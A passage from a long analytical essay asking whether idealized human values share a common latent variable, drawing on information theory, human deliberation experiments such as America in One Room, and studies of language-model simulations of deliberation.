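| 9 | 1.198 | 0.463 |
| 99 | 2.826 | 0.496 |

When V is continuous and the batches are large, a second batch doubles the data and halves the remaining variance, so it always adds about half a bit of information about V. However many runs the first batch has, a continuous V has some detail too fine for it to settle. A yes-or-no V has a fixed gap between its values, so enough runs make the noise much smaller than the gap, and one batch can nearly settle V. For a continuous V, the missing half bit matters less as the batches grow. With a million runs in each, the two batches share about 9.5 bits, and half a bit is about 5 percent of that.

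Rounding V doesn't fully solve the problem. If we round finely, many weights lie so close to a boundary that the two batches give different rounded values. If we round coarsely, as Carol did when she kept only the majority of her coin flips, the batches share a lot of information that isn't in the rounded value. Defenders of V would do better to look first at questions whose reflective answers fall into a few distinct types.

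### Does a stochastic latent guarantee a deterministic one?

Several of the best latents above are random even for someone who knows both conclusions. One example is Wyner's hidden verdict, which has a total error of 0.342 bits in the stochastic form. The best function of the two conclusions has a total error of 0.469 bits, about 1.4 times as much. If this ratio could be arbitrarily large for other pairs of conclusions, a V that is good in the stochastic sense might have no counterpart that people could read off anyone's actual conclusion.

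*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published on 22 August 2025, gave a flawed proof that the ratio never exceeds 9. The proof replaced the latent with a fresh value drawn using only one of the two observables, and assumed that this resampling would increase the other errors by no more than a fixed factor. In October 2025, two readers showed that this assumption is false if we measure the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

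Lorell then proved a version of the step for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The fresh value has no redundancy error for the observable used to draw it, and each of its other errors is at most five times the sum of the original three. This was only a partial repair, because the conjecture measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may not be small even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is.

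Lorell produced the complete proof of August 2026 over about a month, with the help of large language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem applies to any two observables with finitely many values and to any latent Λ over them. There is always some function of the observables, Γ, for which

m(Γ) + r1(Γ) + r2(Γ) ≤ c × (m(Λ) + s1(Λ) + s2(Λ))

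where c is one constant for all cases. In the first version c was 1771. Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose and didn't try to explain where the number came from. A machine-checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the intended one, and some readers raised this worry. One of them had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture, without AI assistance, and found that Lorell's proof could be adapted to establish that too.

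Other contributors, also working with AI systems, soon reduced the constant to 698 and later to 96, the lowest figure announced so far. They also proved versions for more than two observables, with bounds that depend on the number of observables. The smallest constant that would work is probably much lower. Lorell's numerical searches suggested a value of about 1.84, and a later lower bound was about 1.95. He expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

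The size of the theorem's constant matters in practice. Suppose the conclusions of reflective people had a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.001 bits. With a constant of 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic natural latent with a total error of at most 1.77 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no V because a latent that never varies would already do better. With a constant of 96, the bound is 0.096 bits, which is small enough to be useful. But for errors as large as those of the pair who disagree 10 percent of the time, even a constant of 96 gives no useful guarantee.

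The theorem also concerns the total of the three errors, and a version that held the mediation error fixed would be false. For the same pair, a latent that reveals Ann's answer with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank reduces the mediation error from 0.531 to 0.526 bits and adds about 0.005 bits of redundancy error. No function of the two answers can match this. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, and every other function has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits. An investigator who wants a V that people can read off actual conclusions may therefore have to accept a slightly larger mediation error than the best stochastic latent has.

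## What do deliberations that people have held reveal about those they never hold?

The examples above assumed rates of disagreement. To estimate real ones, we have to look at deliberations that people have held. We can learn some features of the joint distribution over outcomes from these deliberations, but not others, however many people take part.

### One person cannot deliberate twice

Ann could deliberate with people who share her views or with her fiercest critics. She has a potential outcome for each, but we can observe at most one, so we can't observe whether her conclusion depends on her company. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. We see her year-end test score under the program she took but not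 the score she would have had under the other, so we can't observe the new program's effect on her.

*Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, treats this as a missing-data problem. A patient called Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, at least half of the information needed to calculate the surgery's effect on her is missing. If neither of two deliberations is run, all of the information needed to compare their outcomes is missing.

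Holland described two ways around the problem, and both depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested. The first is to assume that the person or object doesn't change between trials. If you flick a light switch off and then on, you conclude that the switch controls the light because you assume that the first flick had no lasting effect on the room. That assumption is implausible for Ann, since reflection is supposed to have a lasting effect on her. The second is to assign many people at random to one condition or the other and compare the averages. This gives the average effect of like-minded company, but it doesn't show how each person's two conclusions are related.

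For example, suppose half of the people who deliberate in like-minded company conclude yes, and so do half of those who deliberate among critics. Each person's two conclusions would always match if company made no difference to anyone, and would never match if it reversed everyone's conclusion. The data would look the same in both cases, however many people took part.

Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out the general limits, which take only a few lines to derive for yes-or-no answers. Let p and q be the proportions of people who would say yes in each condition, and let j be the proportion who would say yes in both. Since j can't exceed either p or q, it is at most the smaller of the two. The proportion who would say yes in at least one condition is p + q − j, which can't exceed 1. So

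max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q)

The two conclusions match in a proportion 1 − p − q + 2j of people. If p and q are both one half, this is 2j, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The information they share is 1 bit if they always match, 0 if they match half the time, and 1 bit again if they never match. The table adds two other cases:

| What the data show | How often the two conclusions match | Information they share |
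|---|---|---|
| Half say yes in each condition | 0 to 100% | 0 to 1 bit |
| 90% say yes in each condition | 80 to 100% | 0 to 0.47 bits |
| Half say yes in each condition, and an earlier questionnaire predicts who will | 80 to 100% | 0.28 to 1 bit |

In the last row, the questionnaire divides people into two equal groups. In both conditions, 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other say yes. The limits then apply within each group, so company cannot reverse everyone's answer. Good predictors of people's conclusions can therefore guarantee some shared information even though nobody deliberates twice.

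These limits concern one person's alternative deliberations. The observables chosen earlier are the conclusions of different people or groups on the same question, and an investigator can see all of these. Ann and Ben can both deliberate, as can two separate groups, and the investigator can count how often their conclusions match over many questions. Several experiments come close to this design, though none lasts anything like a thousand years.

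### Parallel worlds

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether a society would divide along the same lines if its history started again. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 2,271 people in the first experiment, and assigned them at random to ten "worlds". Participants did not know that other worlds existed. They agreed or disagreed with 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers and the great books, chosen because people had few settled opinions about them. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's earlier respondents were more likely to agree. In the other two, they could not.

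Information about the parties more than doubled the gap between them, but the direction of the gap was close to arbitrary. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties' positions were reversed. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favorable party in at least one world and Republicans were in at least one other. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the more favorable party differed 49 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance, so the result in one world gave almost no information about which party would favor a statement in another.

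Small accidents at the beginning had large effects. The gap between the parties among the first ten respondents correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap among people who answered without seeing the parties' views predicted that later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper later gives 0.43).

Each of these worlds probably has a good natural latent. If we split a world's later respondents into two halves, we could tell from either half which party had taken which side. But that latent reflects the history of one world, and it disappears if X1 and X2 come from different worlds. A researcher who could see only one world might easily mistake this latent for a deep difference between Democrats and Republicans.

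This is a problem for V, because the questions that would give V content are those whose reflective answers we can't predict, and early chance can most affect the answers to unfamiliar questions. But the participants never exchanged arguments. They saw which party was more favorable, partly through the color of the text, and then answered.

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, suggests that attention to the content of a question makes separate worlds more alike. Participants first picked an explanation for their party's position, then competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would be more likely to agree, and finally gave their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected these extra tasks to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it. The opinions of people who answered without seeing the parties' views now correlated at 0.69 with the results in the other worlds, compared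 with 0.42 for the first ten respondents. The researchers suspect that the tasks drew attention away from earlier responses and towards the statement's own appeal. A few minutes spent on such tasks is hardly reflection, but the result is a small piece of evidence that thinking about a question reduces the role of chance.

### Like-minded groups

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Discussion made the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues.

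Psychologists call this group polarization. The usual explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favor and also adjust their views to fit in with the others. If so, the outcome depends heavily on the views the group started with. Two groups from Boulder would probably reach similar conclusions, and a natural latent over those conclusions could have plenty of content, but most of it would be the politics the participants arrived with.

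The Colorado result also matters for how we specify Ann's reflection. In the specification above, she deliberates with four copies of herself, a group about as like-minded as possible. If copies behave like the Boulder groups, they would push Ann further in the direction she already leaned, and Ben's copies would do the same to him. Ann and Ben could end up further apart than if neither had deliberated.

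### Juries that hear the same case

Mock juries are especially useful because many separate groups can decide the same case. In one experiment, 899 people in Austin, Texas, assessed 28 personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was from 0 to 6, some rated how severely they wanted to punish it on a similar scale, and others named an amount of punitive damages. The researchers then simulated juries of twelve by drawing people at random and taking their median answer, with no discussion.

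Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman report in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* that one jury's answer on the rating scales predicted another's well, but its answer in dollars predicted another's very poorly. The ratings were also similar across race, income, age and education. The paper mainly uses "predictable" to mean that one group's judgment predicts another's, which is close to redundancy. A jury's ratings reveal a shared judgment of severity, whereas its dollar award mixes that judgment with a private idea of how much money counts as a severe punishment.

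The researchers then tested whether real discussion would remove the noise, with 3,048 citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 juries of about six people each. Discussion made the dollar awards more erratic. It raised the large awards, often dramatically, and lowered the small ones. In 21 percent of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest award any member had favored beforehand. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning arguments for a higher award tend to be more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. On the rating scale, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

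The book *Punitive Damages*, which covers experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 people, also reports that people broadly agree in their moral judgments but set erratic awards. The form of the answer matters a lot for V, because two groups might agree about how much future people matter and still name very different percentages of national income to spend on them. Dollar awards are erratic partly because the scale has no upper limit and no reference point. People's answers vary much less when researchers supply a standard, so a specification that asked for a number would need to include a standard too.

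The agreement on severity is limited evidence for a shared variable. Any list that runs from minor carelessness to gross recklessness will produce similar rankings, and people from one country share much of their culture. The agreement also appeared before anyone deliberated, so it doesn't show that discussion leads separate groups to the same conclusion.

### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known evidence that deliberation brings people together comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, has them discuss the issues in small groups, and surveys them again. James Fishkin, who developed the method, told Salon (2025) that it had been used in 160 cases around the world. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters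 from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas deliberating in groups of about 13. They had trained moderators, panels of competing experts, and briefing materials that gave arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part, and their views hardly changed.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. By an early count that Stanford News (2021) reported, the parties moved closer on 22 of these, and on 19 the movement was statistically significant. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, with gaps calculated before rounding:

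| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | 8.7 → 9.2 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
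| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

On all five proposals, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved in the same direction, although the movements on the Green New Deal were too small to be statistically significant. On immigration, the gap shrank because Republicans moved further than Democrats. If the parties had met in the middle, Democrats would have moved the other way. Something pushed both parties in the same direction, and a natural latent could explain this kind of dependence.

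One candidate is factual knowledge. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home fell from 79 to 40 percent. Many Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, but learned in the discussions that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. This fits theories in which what a person would want if she were better informed counts for more than what she wants now.

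The choice of materials may also explain why opinions moved in the same direction, since everyone read the same briefing and heard the same experts. Fishkin and colleagues point out that committees with opposing views checked the briefing for balance, and that in earlier polls people who received only information changed their views little or not at all. This makes it less likely that the briefing alone caused the shift, but different facts and experts might still have led the discussions to another result.

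The roughly 40 Dallas groups also make poor separate observables, because they met together in plenary sessions and heard the answers to each other's questions. The averages for each party don't show whether the groups reached similar views. A better test for V would keep the groups apart and give some of them different but equally balanced materials. If every group still moved the same way on refugees, the briefing would be a much less plausible explanation.

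The Dallas and Colorado results conflict less than they appear to, because the groups were set up differently. The Dallas groups mixed people of different parties, moderators made sure that both sides' arguments came up, and participants recorded their final views in private, without a vote. The Colorado groups were like-minded. Which way people move evidently depends on who takes part and how the discussion works, so a description of a deliberation that is never run has to specify both.

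The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a short teaching guide to the experiment, describes the moderation as a short-run effect, and one of its discussion questions is why people "ultimately went back to their old views". If they did, their conclusions on Sunday afternoon and a year later are different observables. Someone looking for V would have to decide whether participants had forgotten what they learned, come under pressure from friends at home, or thought further and changed their minds again.

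### The same person a week later

The closest we can get to running one person's deliberation twice is to ask her the same question twice. Psychologists have done this with sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should cause one death to prevent several. In one test, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas on a seven-point scale and judged them again six to eight days later. The second round used different names for the characters to make the dilemmas harder to remember. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, and about 14 percent of judgments switched sides of the scale.

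Suppose each person has a settled leaning on a dilemma, equally likely to go either way, and each answer has the same independent chance of misreporting it. If people reverse their answers 14 percent of the time, that chance must be about 7.6 percent. A single answer then leaves about 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the person's leaning. Two people with identical leanings would also disagree 14 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement between people, or between groups, is therefore noise, and V could be more widely shared than it appears from single answers.

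The reversals don't seem to have come from reflection. In a third round, people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, and fewer than one change in five came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as stable as judgments of dilemmas, and that reasons didn't easily explain the changes there either. We don't know whether long reflection would remove this noise. A person who thinks about a dilemma for a year might settle on whichever answer she happens to favor the week she decides.

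### From a weekend to a thousand years

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions that philosophers of idealized value describe, such as full information and unlimited time. The longest lasted a weekend, and nearly all the participants lived in the United States or Britain. Human groups are still a useful benchmark for simulated ones, and any serious test for V should include them, but we can't assume their results hold for much longer deliberations.

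Slow processes are the main difficulty. Suppose that on each day of reflection, a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching her answer to a yes-or-no question for no good reason. Among 526 people over three days, we would expect 0.16 switches, so the researchers would most likely see none. Over a thousand years, each person would switch about 37 times on average. Two people who started out agreeing would by then agree only half the time, and their conclusions would share no information.

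Suppose instead that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of discovering an argument for yes so good that she never changes her mind again. The weekend would look the same, because even if everyone started at no, the expected number of discoveries would be only 0.16. After a thousand years, practically everyone would say yes. The large shifts in Dallas came from faster processes, such as learning the crime figures, so they are weak evidence about which slow process, if either, would operate once people had no more facts to learn.

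## Can simulated deliberations supply the missing outcomes?

No experiment on people can last long enough to separate slow drift from slow discovery. A simulation might, because a computer can generate years' worth of argument in a few days and restart from the same point any number of times. A simulator is a model, usually a large language model, that samples deliberations on behalf of particular people. If the sampled conclusions resembled those Ann and Ben would reach, an investigator could look for V in them.

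### From people to error estimates

Researchers who simulate deliberation already take the first four of these steps. A search for V would add the fifth:

1. Choose the people and the questions. The people should share as little as possible apart from being human, and the list of questions stays fixed from then on.
2. Condition the simulator on data about each person. The investigator gives the model Ann's age and job, her answers to a survey or the transcript of a long interview, and instructs it to respond as she would.
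3. Run many deliberations. Simulated people read material and exchange arguments for a set number of rounds. Each run has its own random reading order, and separate groups never see each other's transcripts.
4. Code the outcomes. Each simulated person gives a final answer in a fixed format, such as yes, no or undecided.
5. Pick a candidate for V and estimate m, r1 and r2 from the coded answers.

Coding the outcomes requires care. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had each simulated person choose between two positions before the debate and after every round, and kept these choices out of the conversation. They also removed labels and shuffled the two positions, because labels and order can affect a language model's answers.

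A richer coding preserves more of what people think. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses a survey in which participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policies. But a richer coding needs more questions, because small samples make unrelated answers look related. If two unrelated answers each have k possible values, the shared information estimated from N questions will average about (k − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits instead of zero. With 1,000 questions, this error is less than 0.001 bits for yes-or-no answers and about 0.01 bits for answers with five values. A full ranking of five policies has 120 possible values, and reducing the error to 0.1 bits would take more than 100,000 questions.

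To illustrate the fifth step, suppose the simulator answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions for Ann, for Ben and for a separate panel of 100 people. The candidate for V is the panel's majority verdict, which is yes on half the questions. Ann and Ben each match the verdict on 950 questions, with the mismatches spread evenly between yes and no. Someone who hears only Ann's answer, or only Ben's, has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, so r1 and r2 are both 0.286. To estimate m, the investigator counts the questions on which Ann and Ben both differ from the verdict. If their departures were unrelated, there would be two or three such questions, and m would be close to zero. If there were 20, m would be about 0.046 bits, because Ann and Ben would share something that the panel's verdict leaves out.

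### What simulation adds and what it replaces

A simulated person can forget a deliberation and begin again, which a real person can't do. An investigator can give the simulated Ann like-minded company in one run and fierce critics in the next, and see both outcomes. The investigator can also change one thing at a time, such as the order of the books or whether the library contains the egoist novel. Running nine deliberations for each question and taking the majority answer removes most of the independent noise. A simulator gives a probability for every combination of conclusions, whereas experiments on people only set limits on how often a person's conclusions from two deliberations would match.

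Simulation could also help Nora and Felix, who disagreed about whether reflection converges and had no way to settle it. If both agreed to use one simulator's distribution as their reference, they would be looking for a latent over the same probabilities.

But these probabilities come from the simulator. Let P be the distribution of real conclusions and Q the simulator's distribution. The investigator wants the errors under P but measures them under Q. Nora's and Felix's distributions were close by the usual measure and still gave completely different latents, so even a nearly accurate simulator could mislead the investigator.

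Some features of Q also come from the software. If two runs never exchange text and use separate random numbers, their outcomes are independent given the question, the two personal descriptions and the simulator. The investigator would find this mediator for any simulator and any people, so finding it is not evidence about human values.

### Simulating particular people

The best evidence about individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An automated voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. In the study's current version, the researchers gave a language model different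 information about each person and compared its answers with hers, leaving out survey questions that overlapped with that information:

| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Her other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
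| Both, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulated "Ann" built from her age, sex and region predicts her answers hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The interviews make a large difference. The study's first version reported 85 percent for interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own answers, so it is higher than the share of answers the model got right. Calculated the same way, the figure in the current version is 87 percent for interviews alone.

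Interviews and surveys did not help predict what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, the simulations' average error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined. Predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players' choices were closer than people's to the one that earns the most. This is a bad sign for V if people's choices show more of what they value than their survey answers do.

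The simulations also made a person's attitudes on different topics look more closely connected than they are. Across pairs of survey questions, people's answers had an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.36 for simulations based on demographic facts and 0.21 for simulations based on interviews and surveys. If the answers followed bell curves, these correlations would correspond to about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.03 bits of shared information, so even the better simulation would overstate the shared information about threefold. Park and colleagues warn that accurate predictions for individuals do not guarantee an accurate picture of a population, which matters here because a search for V needs the joint distribution.

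### Simulating a group discussion

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduced a benchmark called DelibSim. Each run has five simulated participants and one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 12 topics, 11 model configurations, three sets of instructions and five repeats give 1,980 runs. In a third of them, the participants only complete a survey twice, which shows how much answers change without any discussion. In the other 1,320, they discuss the topic for two rounds between the surveys.

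The benchmark scores the quality of the talk, including how well agents justify their claims and whether they engage with each other respectfully. It measures diversity by the average distance between two participants' survey answers. It also uses the Deliberative Reason Index from political science, which compares how similar each pair of participants' views on the considerations are with how similar their policy rankings are. The index reaches its maximum of 1 if the two similarities match for every pair. Participants who disagree about policy can still score well if they disagree about the considerations to the same degree.

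| Measure | Simulated groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Distance between participants before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Distance after discussion | 6.8 to 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The simulated participants' discussions are about as good as people's, but their views start about a third as far apart. Discussion then moves them slightly further apart, whereas it brings people closer together. The comparison of quality is less exact than it looks because the human score comes from a different event, a deliberative poll called Europolis. Flechtner reports that the index rose most for a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell for questions about Swiss health-care reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden, which depend more on values.

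The distances can't be converted into bits. Five agents who all give the answer everyone expected are close together but share no information. The finding still matters for V, because an investigator who used these agents as observables would find agreement that real participants have to work for and often don't reach.

To make the agents more diverse, Flechtner also grouped real assembly members by their survey answers, turned each group's views into a written profile, and gave the profiles to the agents. In 60 deliberations, the starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The agents converged on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas real assembly members converged more on the policies. The pilot is small, but it suggests that correcting the starting positions doesn't by itself correct how agents change their minds.

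### What simulated groups lose, and where they move

Simulated groups also lose information as they talk. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke each of 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements, and marked as important those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial stance. After three rounds, 22 to 72 percent of the important facts had disappeared from the agents' statements, depending on the model and on who could hear whom. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1 agents' stances became steadily more alike.

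On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 68 percent of the important facts when they talked to each other and only 19 percent when they didn't. A dropped fact isn't necessarily lost, since the agents may regard it as settled. But groups also reached the wrong verdict in 19 percent of clear-cut moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Ann's simulated reading group could therefore agree partly because it has stopped discussing the facts that would have divided it.

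Discussion also shifts agents' moral judgments toward accepting direct harm for the greater good. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six language models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Each model rated the act first alone, then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. Like human groups, all six models rated such harm more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

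The reasons for the shift seem to differ between human groups and models. A recent study of human groups attributed it to greater sensitivity to consequences. The average across the models looked similar, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it did more good. Llama 3.3 moved further in that direction but also became more favorable to actions with worse overall outcomes. An investigator who saw only the average rating would think that the simulation had reproduced human deliberation.

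Jang and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison between simulated and real deliberation. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six language models, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age, and put them in groups of six.

Among real panelists who took a side, 57.0 percent favored finishing the reactors at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the issue, and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, it ranged from 31 to 49 percent, so every model ended with a majority against the reactors. Agents who saw only their own earlier statements ended within nine percentage points of the agents who debated, so most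 of the movement did not depend on hearing others' arguments.

The test has weaknesses, since the agents had three rounds instead of three days and the researchers knew only five facts about each respondent. Agents built from two-hour interviews might do better, although Park's study did not have them deliberate. Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulated debates: bringing out arguments for people to examine. Those arguments could help with V too, for instance as reading material for separate human groups.

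### Why matching short-term behavior isn't enough

Even if future simulators pass all these tests, a perfect match on surveys would show only that a simulator reproduces Ann as she is now. Two simulators could reproduce every answer she gives this year even if one treated her as easily persuaded and the other as stubborn. Their predictions for her after a thousand years of argument could be very different.

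Short debates are a better test because they measure change, but small errors can build up over many rounds. If the simulated Ann has a 99.9 percent chance of matching the real Ann's step in each round, the chance that she never departs from the real Ann is 98 percent over 20 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 rounds.

If every route leads the real Ann to the same conclusion, and the simulator's routes lead there too, even a crude simulator could get the conclusion right, because an error in round 40 would change only the route. If her conclusion depends on the route, the error may never be corrected. A long simulation is therefore most trustworthy if reflection converges, but the simulation was supposed to test whether it does.

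The loss of facts shows how fast errors can accumulate. In the moral dilemmas, when every GPT-4.1 agent heard all the others, each round preserved 76 to 79 percent of the important facts that had survived the previous one. If that rate continued, less than 1 percent would be left after 20 rounds. The rate might level off, and an investigator could give the agents a written record to consult, but a method that works for three rounds may not work for thousands.

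A particular risk here is that a simulator gets the right result for the wrong reason. Language models and people both become more accepting of harm for the greater good after group discussion, but if different processes cause the change, we have no reason to expect their views to stop shifting at the same point. Training can't easily fix this, because language models learn from texts by people who had at most a lifetime to think.

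Some tests are also easier than they look because the model already knows the real outcome. All six models in the Korean study correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly. That knowledge didn't help their agents, and giving the plant a fictional name made little difference. But if simulated and real outcomes did match in another test, then before crediting the simulator with predicting anyone's reflection, investigators would have to rule out that the model had simply remembered the outcome.

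### Proposals to extrapolate values by simulation

Some researchers argue that simulation is still the most practical way to learn what people would value. *Simulating Values*, a chapter of an online book about social simulation, proposes training language models on decades of opinion surveys, testing whether they predict how values changed, and then projecting the changes forward to a society that has had time to reflect. The chapter argues that philosophers' accounts of idealized values remain thought experiments because nobody says how to compute the answer, whereas a forecast can at least turn out to be wrong. Decisions can't wait for everyone to reflect, but a forecast could approximate the result. The output would be a distribution over value systems, so an AI that used it as a goal would be cautious where the value systems conflict.

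In a first test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the 2024 results of 17 survey questions from their past results. Its average error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for extending the trend in a straight line and 10.6 for predicting the historical average. The chapter describes this as 2.2 times better than the baseline, by which it means the historical average, but it is only 1.5 times better than the straight line. Every method missed the largest change, a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024, which may partly reflect a change in survey methods.

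The chapter nevertheless projects acceptance of 80 percent in 2100, with an 80 percent chance that the figure will be between 69 and 91. That range is narrower than the one for 2050, which runs from 57 to 87. It is hard to see why the forecast should be more certain for 2100 than for 2050, especially after an unexpected drop of 17 points in two years.

A more basic difficulty is that a society's opinions can change without anyone reflecting. The author lists generational replacement among the main causes of change, where older people die and younger people with different views take their place. This may help predict a survey in 2050, but it isn't evidence about what any of today's respondents would conclude after long thought. The author considers it a fair objection that someone has to decide what counts as reflection, and replies that researchers should state their choices openly.

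Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, simulate people's long-term interests and relate this to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. They borrow a distinction from political theory between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interests. They created 100 fictional American voters and had language models vote for them in both roles. As a trustee, a model estimates how good each policy would be for the voter over short and long periods, up to 30 years in one version, and votes for the option with the higher weighted total. They argue that copying people's stated preferences can work against their interests, and that a trustee could apply knowledge the voter lacks.

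On topics where experts agree, such as vaccination, trustees that gave more weight to the long term voted more often with the experts. But the models already favored the experts' side on these topics before they had any information about a voter, so the result can't show whether the trustees were reasoning about voters' interests or reverting to the models' own views. On contested topics, the trustees also moved towards the models' views. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 percent. The method also estimates a person's interests without simulating the deliberation through which she would come to see them.

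*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that any goal defined by what humanity would want requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first. It instead proposes a minimum standard for AI systems of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it says almost any set of goals depends on. Researchers can check a system's accuracy and competence against outside facts today, but they can't do this for Ann's conclusion after a thousand years. That is a sensible reason to prefer the standard as a goal for AI. The standard doesn't help establish whether V exists, though, because people could all need accuracy and honesty and still reach unrelated conclusions about what to use them for.

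## When does agreement among simulated deliberations come from the simulator?

An investigator who simulates Ann and Ben will usually use one language model for both. If the simulated Ann and Ben agree, the cause could be something the two people have in common, or it could be the model, which wrote both conclusions. The simulator prior, S, consists of the answers that a simulator tends to give regardless of whom it is simulating. Agreement that comes from S and not from V is spurious redundancy.

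V and S both influence every simulated run. V influences how Ann's run ends through the data about her in the model's instructions and through what the model has learned about people in general. S influences it whatever the instructions contain. The other causes, which are facts peculiar to Ann and the random numbers the software uses to pick each word, are private to her run. Ben's run has its own private causes but the same V and S. If the runs never exchange text, V and S together mediate between them, so a natural latent over the simulated conclusions could contain V, S, or some of each.

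### When a lean carries no information

A simulator's strong lean toward one answer doesn't by itself create shared information. If the investigator knows how the simulator leans on a fixed question, Ann's run and Ben's run share zero bits, however often they agree. The same was true of two people's answers when the observer knew what share of the population would say yes.

The runs share information if she doesn't know which way the simulator leans. They also do if the simulator leans one way on some questions in a list and the other way on the rest, and someone draws a question from that list without telling her which question it is. A search for V uses conclusions on randomly drawn questions, so S can create shared information even for an investigator who knows her simulator very well.

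### Two variables that the data cannot name

Suppose that on each question, V and S are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Each run gives S's answer with probability 0.8 and V's answer otherwise.

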